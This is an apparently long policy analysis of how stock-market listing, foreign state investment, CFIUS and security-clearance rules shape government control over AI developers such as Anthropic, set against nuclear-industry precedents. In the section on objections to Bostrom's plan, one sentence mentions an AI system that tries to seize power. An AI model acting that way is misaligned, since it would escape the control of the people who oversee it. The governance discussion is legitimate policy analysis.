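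Listing does make these suits easier to start. Shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need at least 2% of the shares to enforce the balancing duty, and 2% of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion at the IPO price. In a listed one they need 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, and they may pool their holdings. About 24,000 Anthropic shares would have been enough at $83 each. A campaign group could buy that many and sue, arguing that the board had neglected its public purpose by working for the Pentagon. An investor who wanted the company to take Pentagon work could sue if it refused, though both suits would probably fail.

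A shareholder has a more promising claim if the company hid the government's pressure. If Anthropic knew officials were about to reimpose export controls and told investors no such risk existed, anyone who bought shares relying on that assurance could sue when the price fell. The case would depend on what Anthropic had told investors, so the business judgment rule would offer little protection. Fear of such suits gives boards a reason to publicise official threats, which a private company might prefer to settle quietly.

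### More cash and larger bills

A government can sometimes direct a company because it pays for the company's research. Anthropic had little need for government money even before its IPO. The Pentagon contract it won in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million, whereas its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about $17 billion. Mowshowitz calculated from the S-1 that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. The IPO and the private sale raised another $119.5 billion, most of which went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold stock. Few companies that can raise this much from investors will accept government control in exchange for a subsidy.

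But Anthropic also has its $900 billion of commitments to meet. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), it expects to incur nearly half of that before the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would bring in only $68 billion a year, and it would have to pay salaries out of that too, so it has to grow. It has some flexibility, because about $214 billion of the commitments come with termination rights or depend on conditions that the parties have yet to meet.

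These spending commitments make an export order more threatening. To be sure of complying with the June 2026 order, Anthropic disabled the restricted models for all customers, both at home and abroad. A month without any sales would have cost it about $5.7 billion in revenue at the third-quarter rate, while nearly $6 billion a month in commitments was falling due. Even before the IPO, the company's $131 billion in savings would have covered 22 months of those payments with no revenue, ignoring all other costs. A long ban on foreign sales would instead hurt the company by reducing its growth, because customers who moved to a competitor might not come back. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, warned in June that foreign customers might drift towards suppliers in their own countries (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*).

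Investors' demand for growth may also make a company less willing to restrain itself. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes how a listed Anthropic could face hostile questions every quarter if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot while Anthropic held back for safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's public benefit duties. Anthropic's founders can outvote such investors, but the company still needs a good share price to raise money and pay its staff in stock.

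A listed company can more easily accept a rule that binds every developer, because no competitor gains from it. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A government that asks one listed developer to hold back voluntarily is therefore likely to meet more resistance than before the IPO. It has more leverage if it can credibly threaten the company's growth or restrict all developers at once.

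### Would investors punish a government for a harsh measure?

Listing also creates a group of voters with money at stake. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for retail investors, individuals who buy on their own account. Others may come to own shares without choosing to, because funds that track a stock-market index buy a company's shares once the index includes it, and many pension savers hold such funds. If an official order cut the share price by a third, millions of people could see the loss in their accounts the same day.

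Retail investors' stake is small at first. The IPO covered about 6% of Anthropic, so they bought at most 1.2% of the company, worth about $19 billion. Many savers already had a larger indirect interest through Amazon and Alphabet, which together owned 28%. The group of retail investors will grow as employees and early investors sell their shares on the market.

Index investors also have less reason to complain about a measure against one company than people who own shares only in that company. A typical American index fund also holds Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. If the government shut down Claude for a month, many customers would move to Gemini or to models on Microsoft's cloud, and the fund would recover part of its loss. The fund couldn't recover losses this way if a measure hit the whole industry. Public shareholders may therefore protect the sector from severe regulation better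 than they protect any one developer.

### What happened to share prices under chip export controls

Researchers can use American controls on chips and other advanced technology to measure how much state action costs investors. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to American suppliers when the government restricted their sales to selected Chinese firms. It uses an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return expected without the news. For example, Nvidia's shares fell about 7% the day after it disclosed the H20 requirement, while the Nasdaq index fell about 3%, so a simple comparison with the index would attribute about four percentage points of the fall to the news about Nvidia.

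The researchers used a more careful prediction, the Fama–French five-factor model, which accounts for movements in the whole market and for differences in returns between small and large companies, cheap and expensive ones, profitable and unprofitable ones, and those that invest heavily or cautiously. The abnormal return is the difference between the actual and predicted return. Over the twenty days after the government announced controls, the suppliers' daily abnormal returns added up to a loss of 2.5%, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's research blog. An earlier version of the study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found no abnormal returns in the ten days before the announcements, so investors apparently had not expected the controls.

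*Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds* reports that the average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value. Total losses were $130 billion, which implies about 150 suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues attribute the losses to the difficulty of replacing Chinese customers with buyers at home or in friendly countries.

A 2.5% fall would have taken about $37 billion off Anthropic's value at the IPO price, but retail investors who bought in the offering would have borne less than $500 million of that. The chip figure probably understates what an AI developer could lose, because the suppliers in the study lost some customers and kept selling the same products to everyone else, whereas Anthropic's newest models went offline for all customers in June.

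The US government kept imposing export controls despite these losses. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a working paper published by the US Census Bureau in 2026. Officials might have imposed more controls if investors had lost nothing, and modest losses at 150 suppliers attract less attention than a large loss at one famous company. But this record offers little evidence that a falling share price protects a company from government restrictions.

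Officials can also argue that the controls did little damage to the technology itself. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, looked at research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries. Its paper *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. A company can lose market value without cutting its research, and a government that cares more about technological leadership than about shareholders may accept that loss.

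Investors were also fairly tolerant of political risk in Anthropic's case. When the June order took its newest models offline, the company was valued at nearly $1 trillion, and the government had already blacklisted it once. Five months later, investors paid a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. Rapid revenue growth and the lifting of the order both helped, so we can't use the increase to measure how much the dispute cost the company. But it shows that a company can still sell shares on the stock market after a government has treated it harshly.

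### Listed companies that governments already control

The United States already controls banks that are valuable and widely owned, which is evidence against the fear some people have that a listed AI developer would be too valuable and too widely owned for any government to control. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve forbade Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks, to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, after its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank's shares fell about 9% on the next trading day, but the Federal Reserve kept the cap in place for more than seven years. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors in 2018. American regulators also keep examiners inside the largest banks and forbid the banks to publish the examiners' confidential findings, even though investors would like to read them.

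Arms makers also accept close government control. Lockheed Martin is publicly listed and has many institutional investors, but it still needs official permission to sell weapons abroad and can't tell its shareholders what some of its factories make.

These companies obey the government partly because they depend on it. Banks rely on federal deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank, and Lockheed earns most of its revenue from the US government. Anthropic earns most of its money from private customers and has no comparable protection to lose. Congress could still pass a law that put examiners with the power to limit a company's growth inside AI companies. Public shareholders could lobby against such a law but could not veto it.

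## Does foreign capital weaken the home government's control?

Funds linked to Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Singapore have bought stakes in leading American AI developers. A foreign shareholder could make the US government hesitate to harm a company, because part of the loss would fall on a government it wants good relations with. The shareholder could also gain influence inside the company and use it in ways the US government opposes. Bostrom's proposal for worldwide ownership relies on that hesitation, while American law on foreign investment exists mainly to prevent that influence.

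### Bostrom's plan for worldwide ownership

Under Bostrom's "open global investment" proposal, one or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence, and people and governments anywhere could buy their shares, including governments that compete with the host country. The host, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to take them over.

Wide ownership is the main defence against seizure. Bostrom expects a successful AI company to be a tempting political target, because it would earn enormous profits, employ few people for its size and perhaps take the blame for job losses. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts. An AI company has few factories, but it can distribute its shares widely, which gives powerful people at home and abroad a personal reason to defend its property rights.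 Multinationals building in countries with weak courts already do something similar by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors. Bostrom also hopes that rival governments would feel less need to race against a company, or sabotage it, if they shared in its profits.

The share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes would let a company offer profits to everyone while limiting who controls it. Anybody could buy the one-vote shares. The company could reserve the others for citizens of countries that had accepted a common framework for responsible AI, which would give governments a reason to join. Bostrom suggests a limit of perhaps 20% for any single country. This guards against one dominant foreign owner, but a coalition of five countries could still own the whole company.

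American leaders would also pledge not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom would prefer to have these pledges in laws and treaties but thinks informal statements are better than nothing. Without some assurance, rival governments would have little reason to buy shares, and the company would lack the foreign owners who are supposed to protect it.

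Finally, the company would put a significant part of its computing power abroad. A government that seized the company at home would then capture only some of its data centres, and other countries could respond by seizing the ones on their own soil. Bostrom also describes a technical version, in which several countries hold cryptographic keys and the data centres run only while enough of them keep sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from four, they would keep running if five countries stopped sending messages, but would shut down if a sixth did too.

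The host government would keep a lot of power under this plan. It could block a product, halt the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards, vet technical staff and restrict sales abroad. Bostrom expects it to want full access to the best technology for national security, and suggests regular meetings with a government task force or officials who work inside the company. Bostrom says the host would give up some of its options for commandeering companies, but the pledges concern ownership and taxes, and would not clearly stop a compulsory order under the Defense Production Act.

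### Is worldwide investment more equal than nationalization?

Bostrom argues that open investment would spread the profits and influence from AI more evenly than American state ownership. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.89 for the world's wealth. Bostrom estimates that it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, because the rich own a larger portion of the stock market than of other wealth. In the United States, the top 1% own 54% of public equities and about 35% of total wealth.

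Bostrom assumes that nationalization would give every American an equal stake and everyone else nothing. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population. If we line up everyone in the world from the smallest stake to the largest, the first 95.8% own nothing, and the running total then climbs in a straight line from zero to 100%. The region under that line is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so its area is 0.021. The Gini coefficient is one minus twice that area, or about 0.96.

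Bostrom's assumption of equal stakes makes nationalization look better than it probably would be, since an administration could keep the influence for itself. But he also assumes that people would own AI shares in the same pattern as other shares, whereas founders and early investors hold large blocks of AI shares.

The comparison also changes if we count votes instead of money. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the general vote. If the other 49.9% were as widely spread as the world's shares, the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.95 to 0.96 (1 minus 0.499 times a number between 0.08 and 0.10). This is close to Bostrom's figure for nationalization. Open investment in a company like Anthropic would therefore spread profits more widely than state ownership would, but it would hardly spread control more widely.

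### Objections to the plan

Critics doubt that a government would keep its promises once the technology became decisive, and point out that investors in a Chinese company would have even weaker protection. Bostrom answers that this makes the plan less likely to happen but no less desirable, and that foreign demand for American government bonds shows that investors still trust American commitments. The comparison with bonds is imperfect because the Treasury constantly needs to borrow more, so a default would hurt it immediately, whereas a government would need to seize a decisive technology only once.

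Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, objected that the plan would reward founders and early investors for building something that might kill everyone. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. Bostrom replied that society should be slow to confiscate the gains of people who followed the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large fortunes more. Other critics said the plan does nothing about a company or AI system that tries to seize power. Bostrom said every plan for governing AI has that problem, and that this one at least lets either the company or the government stop a dangerous project.

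Bostrom concedes that foreign shareholders might receive dividends but not the technology, because the host country could still ban exports of its best systems. China would probably continue its own programme even if it owned a large stake in an American company, because a share of the profits is poor compensation for a country that fears the military use of the product.

### How much do foreign states own?

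Foreign state funds own much less of the American developers than Bostrom's 20% cap would allow.

| Fund | State behind it | Developers | Known size of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX (xAI) | Undisclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic, SpaceX (xAI) | Undisclosed |
| GIC and Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic | Undisclosed |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | SpaceX (xAI) | About 0.24% in February 2026 |
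| Oman Investment Authority | Oman | SpaceX (xAI) | Undisclosed |

HUMAIN is an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion funding round shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement carried by Zawya, HUMAIN called itself a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI. After the merger, it held about 0.24% of the combined company, according to a Bloomberg estimate reported by EnterpriseAM. Musk's supervoting shares make HUMAIN's votes negligible.

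We can also use the size of Anthropic's funding rounds to put limits on the undisclosed stakes. GIC and the investment firm Coatue led a $30 billion round in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion (GIC, 2026). That round's investors together received about 7.9% of the company. A $65 billion round followed in May at $965 billion, and its investors together received 6.7%. GIC was one of six co-leaders, and its announcement also names MGX and Temasek among many significant investors. Qatar's fund took part in both rounds and in an earlier one in September 2025, according to Zawya. Each of these funds therefore probably owns a few per cent of Anthropic at most.

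MGX, which Abu Dhabi created to invest in AI, aims for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its recent purchases of OpenAI stock cannot have been large. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to supply $110 billion of the $122 billion round. The remaining $12 billion bought about 1.4% of OpenAI, and MGX could have received only part of that, in addition to any stake it already held.

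The state funds' share of the votes is even smaller. Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the funds presumably hold ordinary Class A shares. A fund with 2% of Class A would have 1% of the general vote. Zinner reports that the chipmaker TSMC, whose largest shareholder is a Taiwanese government fund, bought Class N shares through a subsidiary at the IPO.

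Investors in a private company can negotiate for rights beyond voting, such as regular technical briefings or a seat at board meetings. These rights matter more than the percentage owned because they receive close scrutiny under American law. The agreements that grant them usually end when the company goes public.

### How CFIUS reviews an investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks. The Treasury chairs the committee, whose members include the departments of Defense, Commerce and Justice. It can review any deal that might give a foreign investor control of an American business. An investor may have control with far less than half the votes if, for example, a contract lets it veto the company's most important decisions.

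In 2018 Congress extended the committee's reach to some investments that don't give the investor control, if the business deals with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A chatbot company probably qualifies because of its data alone, since health information about more than a million people is enough. Some of its technology may also count as critical if it is subject to certain export controls.

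The committee can review a small stake in such a business if the investor gets a board seat or observer, a role in important decisions about the technology or data beyond voting its shares, or access to unpublished technical information. The law sets no minimum percentage, so having a board observer exposes even a 1% investor to a review that a 9% investor with none of these rights can normally avoid.

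Most filings are voluntary, but the committee can review an unreported deal years later. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the American dating app Grindr without filing, and the committee later made it sell. An investor must file at least 30 days before closing if the business would need an export licence to share its critical technology with that investor. Filing is also compulsory if a foreign government owns 49% or more of an investor that is buying at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business.

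A short filing leads to an assessment of up to 30 days. A full filing starts a 45-day review, and the committee can add a 45-day investigation if it still has concerns. It may then refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal or order the investor to sell. The process often takes longer because companies withdraw and resubmit their filings while they negotiate. Courts can review whether the procedure was fair, but not the president's judgment of the security risk.

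The committee and the companies usually try to agree on conditions. These may deny the investor access to technical information, require American citizens in certain jobs, keep data in the United States or give officials the right to inspect the company. The agreement binds the American company as well as the investor. A foreign investment can therefore increase the government's control over a developer, because it lets officials demand inspection rights that they could not easily demand from a company with only American owners.

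Suppose a Gulf state's fund buys 4% of a private American AI developer. The shares carry votes, but the fund has no special rights and receives only financial statements. It can complete the purchase without filing because it gains neither control nor the kinds of access that bring a small stake under review.

A year later the fund asks to send an observer to the developer's board. The observer would attend meetings and read the directors' papers but have no vote. This new right brings the fund's investment under the committee's authority, even though the fund is not buying any more shares. The lawyers first check whether the developer would need an export licence to share its technology with the fund. If it would, they have to file and wait at least 30 days before the observer can start. If not, they may still file voluntarily to avoid trouble later.

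The committee would worry that the observer might hear about unreleased models or weaknesses in the company's security. It could insist that the observer be an American citizen whom officials had approved, and that this person leave the room during technical discussions. The fund could accept these conditions, or drop the request and keep its 4% without a review. If it instead bought 4% of a listed developer on the stock exchange, it would also start with votes but no inside access.

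### Secret work for a company with foreign owners

CFIUS examines transactions, but a company that does classified work must also remove or contain any foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) for as long as the work continues. It must tell the government about every foreign holder of 5% or more of any class of its shares, its foreign directors and debts, and any foreign customer that provides at least 5% of its revenue. If officials are not satisfied, they can withhold or suspend the company's clearance.

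The remedy depends on how much power the foreign owner has. If the owner can't elect a director, the company's board may only need to pass a resolution that shuts the owner out of classified matters. An owner that controls the company can sign a special security agreement. The owner keeps a representative on the board, but American directors approved by the government outnumber the representative and handle the classified work. The company may need extra permission for the most sensitive material.

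A proxy board goes further by giving the foreign owner's votes to American citizens with security clearances, who run the company almost as if it had no foreign owner. The owner still receives the profits and decides a few large questions, such as whether to sell the business. Like multi-class shares, the arrangement separates economic rights from voting rights, but it benefits the government instead of the founders.

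A listed company cannot know all its owners, because its shares change hands every second and brokers hold most of them on behalf of clients. It doesn't need to, because thousands of small foreign shareholders who cannot elect a director pose little danger. The rules therefore concentrate on large holders. Securities law requires an investor that passes 5% of a company's voting shares to disclose its stake. If a foreign fund reached 6%, the company would report it to the security officials and its board might pass a resolution. If the fund then won the right to nominate a director, the officials would want a stronger agreement.

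These rules allow even majority foreign ownership. Leonardo DRS, an American defence contractor listed on Nasdaq, belongs mostly to the Italian arms maker Leonardo, whose largest shareholder is the Italian state.

Bostrom's foreign-held keys would be much harder to reconcile with these rules. A foreign government that could help switch off a developer's computers would have influence over any secret work done on them, even if it owned no shares. The United States would probably have to choose between protecting foreign investors in this way and using the company for classified work.

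### Cerebras and its Abu Dhabi customer

Cerebras, a Californian company that makes unusually large AI chips, applied to go public in 2024. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, accounted for 85% of its revenue that year. G42 had also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras stock, which would have given it more than 5% of the company, according to GovConWire's *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public*. The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS, and the review delayed a listing planned for October. American officials were concerned about G42's past ties to China, including to the equipment maker Huawei, although G42 had promised to cut them.

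Cerebras and G42 changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares. They then withdrew their notice because they did not believe CFIUS had jurisdiction over sales of non-voting securities, according to NBC Miami. Non-voting shares do not by themselves rule out jurisdiction, since an investor who holds them can still have a board observer or receive technical information. In March 2025 Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the purchase, and its chief executive publicly thanked President Trump, GovConExec reported.

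Cerebras put off its listing after clearance. Later in 2025 it raised $1.1 billion privately at a valuation of $8.1 billion, and soon afterwards it withdrew its prospectus. By December it no longer listed G42 as an investor, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). It filed again in April 2026, and in May it sold 30 million shares at $185 each, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems prices upsized IPO at $185* (2026). The Information put the company's value at $56 billion, which made a 5% stake worth $2.8 billion, about eight times what G42 had agreed to pay.

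Abu Dhabi remained as important to the business as before. In its prospectus, Cerebras (2026) reported that G42 provided 24% of its revenue in 2025 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, another 62%. Their combined share was 86%, one percentage point more than G42's alone the year before. These two customers could have harmed Cerebras far more by cancelling their orders than a shareholder with a 5% non-voting stake could. A new contract with OpenAI should reduce this dependence over the next few years.

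The American government controlled the sales through export licences. These required Cerebras and its customers to take strict security measures to prevent the technology from being diverted, and officials could revoke the licences even after Cerebras had made the machines. This gave the government power over Cerebras's dealings with its customers, regardless of who owned the shares.

### Do data centres abroad limit the home state?

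Gulf investors often want computing power in their own countries as well as shares in the developers. HUMAIN and xAI plan a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, and G42 is building a large one in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI. Such sites, which are a protection against seizure in Bostrom's plan, protect the computers better than the model. A government that took over a developer's American offices could copy the weights there. Losing the foreign computing power would limit how many people could use the model, but the government might still have enough for its military and intelligence agencies.

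When Washington wants to restrict a model, foreign sites may be a greater obstacle than foreign owners. If the weights are on machines in Abu Dhabi, the local authorities could seize the machines and keep the model running after an American order to shut it down, regardless of who owns the company.

Washington can reduce this risk before the chips leave the country. It can refuse an export licence, demand inspections or forbid the company to store its most capable models at the site. A host country that broke such conditions might keep the machines it had, but it could lose access to replacements and newer chips. This threat is strong while American chips are clearly better than the alternatives, but it would weaken if the host could buy equally good ones from China.

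### What a minority stake is worth to a foreign government

A minority stake gives a foreign government a share of the profits and a closer relationship with the company. It may help the government get a data centre or early access to products, though it is hard to tell how much the shares contribute. For example, HUMAIN agreed on the Saudi data centre with xAI in November 2025, before it bought its stake.

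A fund can also gain influence over a company that hopes for more of its money. Dario Amodei made this point in a memo to Anthropic's staff that Wired published in July 2025. He wanted to accept Gulf investment but warned that the prospect of future funding could give the investors some soft power, making it harder to refuse their other requests, such as for large data centres in the region. The IPO has reduced this pressure, because Anthropic can now raise money from the public.

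A stake also gives a foreign government some legal rights against the company. Like any other holder of $2 million of Anthropic's stock, a state fund could sue the directors over the company's public purpose, though it would probably lose.

These stakes have not protected the developers from the US government so far. GIC and MGX invested in Anthropic in February 2026, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company within weeks. Funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi owned shares in Anthropic when the government restricted its newest models in June. These events do not refute Bostrom's argument, which is mainly about seizure, because the government has not attempted that. But they suggest that stakes of this size do little to prevent lesser measures.

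Some of these funds also have a remedy under investment treaties. These treaties usually bar a government from expropriating a foreign investor without compensation, and many let the investor take its claim to international arbitrators instead of the host country's courts. The United States has trade agreements with Singapore and Oman that contain these protections. It has no comparable treaty with the United Arab Emirates, Qatar or Saudi Arabia, so MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and HUMAIN cannot rely on one unless they invested through a company in a country that has such a treaty with the United States.

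Even GIC or Temasek might struggle to win an arbitration claim under these agreements. They allow each government to take the measures it considers necessary for its essential security, which leaves arbitrators little room to disagree. An export order that lowered the value of Anthropic's shares would probably not count as expropriation. If the fund did win, it would ordinarily receive money, and the government would keep the company. Congress can also override a treaty in American courts with a later law, although the country's international obligations would remain.

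The US Constitution protects more foreign investors than the treaties do. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court applied this to a friendly foreign company in 1931. It is less certain that a fund that is legally part of a foreign state has the same right.

Foreign owners also risk having their shares frozen, a risk American shareholders ordinarily do not face. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the US government freeze property belonging to a foreign state or its citizens once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. The owner keeps title to the shares but cannot sell them or collect dividends. The government used this kind of power against Russia's central bank in 2022. It could do the same to a Gulf fund's shares in an AI developer without freezing the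 property of the company or its American shareholders.

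## How did governments keep control of nuclear technology?

American law has been much stricter about who may own a nuclear reactor than about who may own an AI developer. At first it barred all private owners, American or foreign. In 1946, Congress made a civilian Atomic Energy Commission the owner of the country's fissile material and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run these plants as contractors, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract the work without permission.

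The 1946 Act also ruled out private nuclear power stations. A uranium reactor turns some of its fuel into plutonium as it runs, and the Commission could not license any activity that produced fissile material as a by-product, except for research.

Over the next half-century the government gave up much of its nuclear property in stages:

| From | Power reactors | Reactor fuel | Enrichment plants |
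|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Government | Government | Government |
| 1954 | Private companies, under licence | Government | Government |
| 1964 | Private companies, under licence | Private companies, under licence | Government |
| 1998 | Private companies, under licence | Private companies, under licence | Government, which leased them to a listed company |

### Private reactors and public fuel

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed companies to own power reactors. A commercial licence lasted up to 40 years, and the holder had to give the Atomic Energy Commission any technical information it needed for defence or public safety. The government still owned the fuel, charged companies for using it, and could not supply it on terms that would let a user build a weapon. Many of the utilities that built reactors were listed on the stock exchange, but the government had the same powers over every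 licence holder.

If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Act also let the Commission take back a private reactor's fuel or order the plant to operate. The Commission had to compensate the owner for any damage.

Ten years later Congress ended the government's exclusive right to own reactor fuel in *Public Law 88-489* (1964). Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called state ownership "no longer appropriate" for a growing civilian industry. The law also made private ownership compulsory for power companies within a decade. After 1970 the Commission could supply them with fuel only by selling it, and they had to end their existing leases by mid-1973. Congress still wanted government control of nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others", so companies needed a licence to own the fuel, and the Commission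 could requisition it if it paid compensation.

The government could safely sell the fuel partly because it owned the plants that enriched it. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors need fuel that is 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons need over 90%. From 1969 a company could bring its own uranium to a government plant and pay to have it enriched. The Commission had to refuse to enrich foreign uranium meant for American reactors if domestic mines needed protection. Its monopoly on enrichment therefore gave the government power over the private companies that handled the other steps.

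The government continued inspections after ownership of the fuel changed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing civilian plants in 1975, keeps at least two inspectors at each nuclear power station.

Private owners also depended on the government for protection against lawsuits. In the 1950s insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor, much less than a serious accident could cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability at $560 million, and the government promised to pay the $500 million that insurers would not. This protection came with the licence, and few utilities would have built a reactor without it. The industry has since taken over most of the cost. Each large reactor now carries $500 million of insurance. Its owner may also have to contribute up to about $158 million after a severe accident anywhere in the country, and so has a financial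 interest in how safely competitors operate.

### The bar on foreign owners

The 1954 Act denied a reactor licence to any company that the Commission had reason to believe was "owned, controlled, or dominated" by foreigners, but it did not specify what percentage of foreign ownership was too high. In 2009, Électricité de France (EDF), which belonged mostly to the French state, bought 49.99% of a company that ran several American reactors. But after EDF became the sole owner of a planned reactor in Maryland, a licensing board ruled in 2012 that the project could not have a licence.

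In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress relaxed the ban on foreign control of nuclear reactors. The regulator may now license reactors that belong to governments, companies or citizens of India and most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, if it finds no danger to national security or public safety. The exemption does not cover Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Oman or Singapore, whose funds have bought stakes in AI developers. Those funds could own a small part of an American nuclear utility but not control one. No equivalent law bars a foreign owner from controlling an AI developer, though CFIUS can review the purchase.

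### Knowledge that was secret from the start

Owning the plants and fuel would have given the government less control if anyone could publish instructions for making a bomb. The 1946 Act therefore created a category, Restricted Data, for all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using it to generate power. Information fell into this category automatically and stayed there until the Commission released it, so people later called it "born secret". An early draft of the law would have left basic science unrestricted. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the system, the drafters found it difficult to separate basic science from technical information, so the final version controlled almost everything.

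A person who passed on the data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The FBI had to investigate the employees of contractors and licence holders before they could see the data. The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissile material, and required inventors to report such inventions to the Commission, normally within 60 days.

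Physicists had started this secrecy before the government showed much interest. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others in the United States withheld several papers on fission from publication, including measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but wrongly concluded that graphite would not work. They turned to heavy water instead, but could never obtain enough of it.

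Restricted Data can also cover a private company's own inventions, which ordinary classification generally cannot. In 1992 the Australian company Silex Systems began developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers. In 1996 an American company bought the rights to develop it further. The US Department of Energy then announced in its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) that parts of this privately generated work were Restricted Data. The companies kept their commercial rights but could no longer share the secret parts freely. The US government also needed an agreement with Australia, because American secrecy law alone could not control what an Australian company did at home.

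Officials have rarely used this power to classify privately held information. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called the Department of Energy's decision to do so the first of its kind in more than twenty years and noted that critics considered such classification unconstitutional. Secrecy News later reported that a 1972 notice had told anyone working on isotope separation to contact the Atomic Energy Commission once a process worked, so that it could advise them on secrecy. A former head of the classification office recalled that the government had treated some of the laser-fusion technology of KMS Fusion, a private company, as secret in the early 1970s.

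The courts have never settled whether the government can keep private citizens from publishing information about how nuclear weapons work. In 1979 a judge stopped The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb worked. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

Secrecy was also harder to enforce abroad. In the late 1950s German and Dutch researchers were openly developing gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, for commercial use. According to the National Security Archive, this worried American officials because a compact machine that anyone could buy would make weapons material easier to produce. In 1960 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify the technology. Burr notes in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* that the policy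 did not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, from stealing the technology in the 1970s, or prevent it from later spreading to Iran and North Korea. The secrecy probably slowed the spread, though, since anyone who wanted a working centrifuge had to design or steal one.

### What happened when the government sold its enrichment business

In 1992 Congress moved the government's uranium enrichment business into a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which leased plants in Kentucky and Ohio from the Department of Energy. In July 1998 the government sold all of USEC's shares in an initial public offering. *Uranium Enrichment*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the proceeds at about $1.9 billion, about $800 million more than the government had expected.

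Harper's *Obama Nominee's Past Includes Botched Privatization of Uranium Company* (2009) reports that Congress set eight preconditions for the sale of the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC). The law, printed in the U.S. Code under *United States Enrichment Corporation Privatization* (2014), required the sellers to secure the company's long-term viability, the continued operation of both plants and a reliable domestic supply, and to get the best price they could without sacrificing these aims. The Department of Energy continued to lease facilities to the company but could not lease it any that were needed to make highly enriched uranium. USEC's charter let it redeem shares from foreign holders if their ownership threatened its licences.

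President Clinton set up an Enrichment Oversight Committee, which had to watch for foreign influence over USEC. It was to collect information that ordinary shareholders could not see, such as production costs and a summary of the company's strategic plan. On paper, the government had more insight into USEC than it had into any AI developer in 2026.

USEC's most important public task was to buy uranium from Russia. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads to reactor grade, and the United States would buy it over 20 years for about $12 billion. As the government's agent, USEC paid Russia for the enrichment work in each shipment and resold that work to power companies, usually at a higher price. But the Russian fuel competed with the fuel from USEC's own plants. Critics of the privatization, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz,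 had warned that a profit-seeking company would face a conflict of interest.

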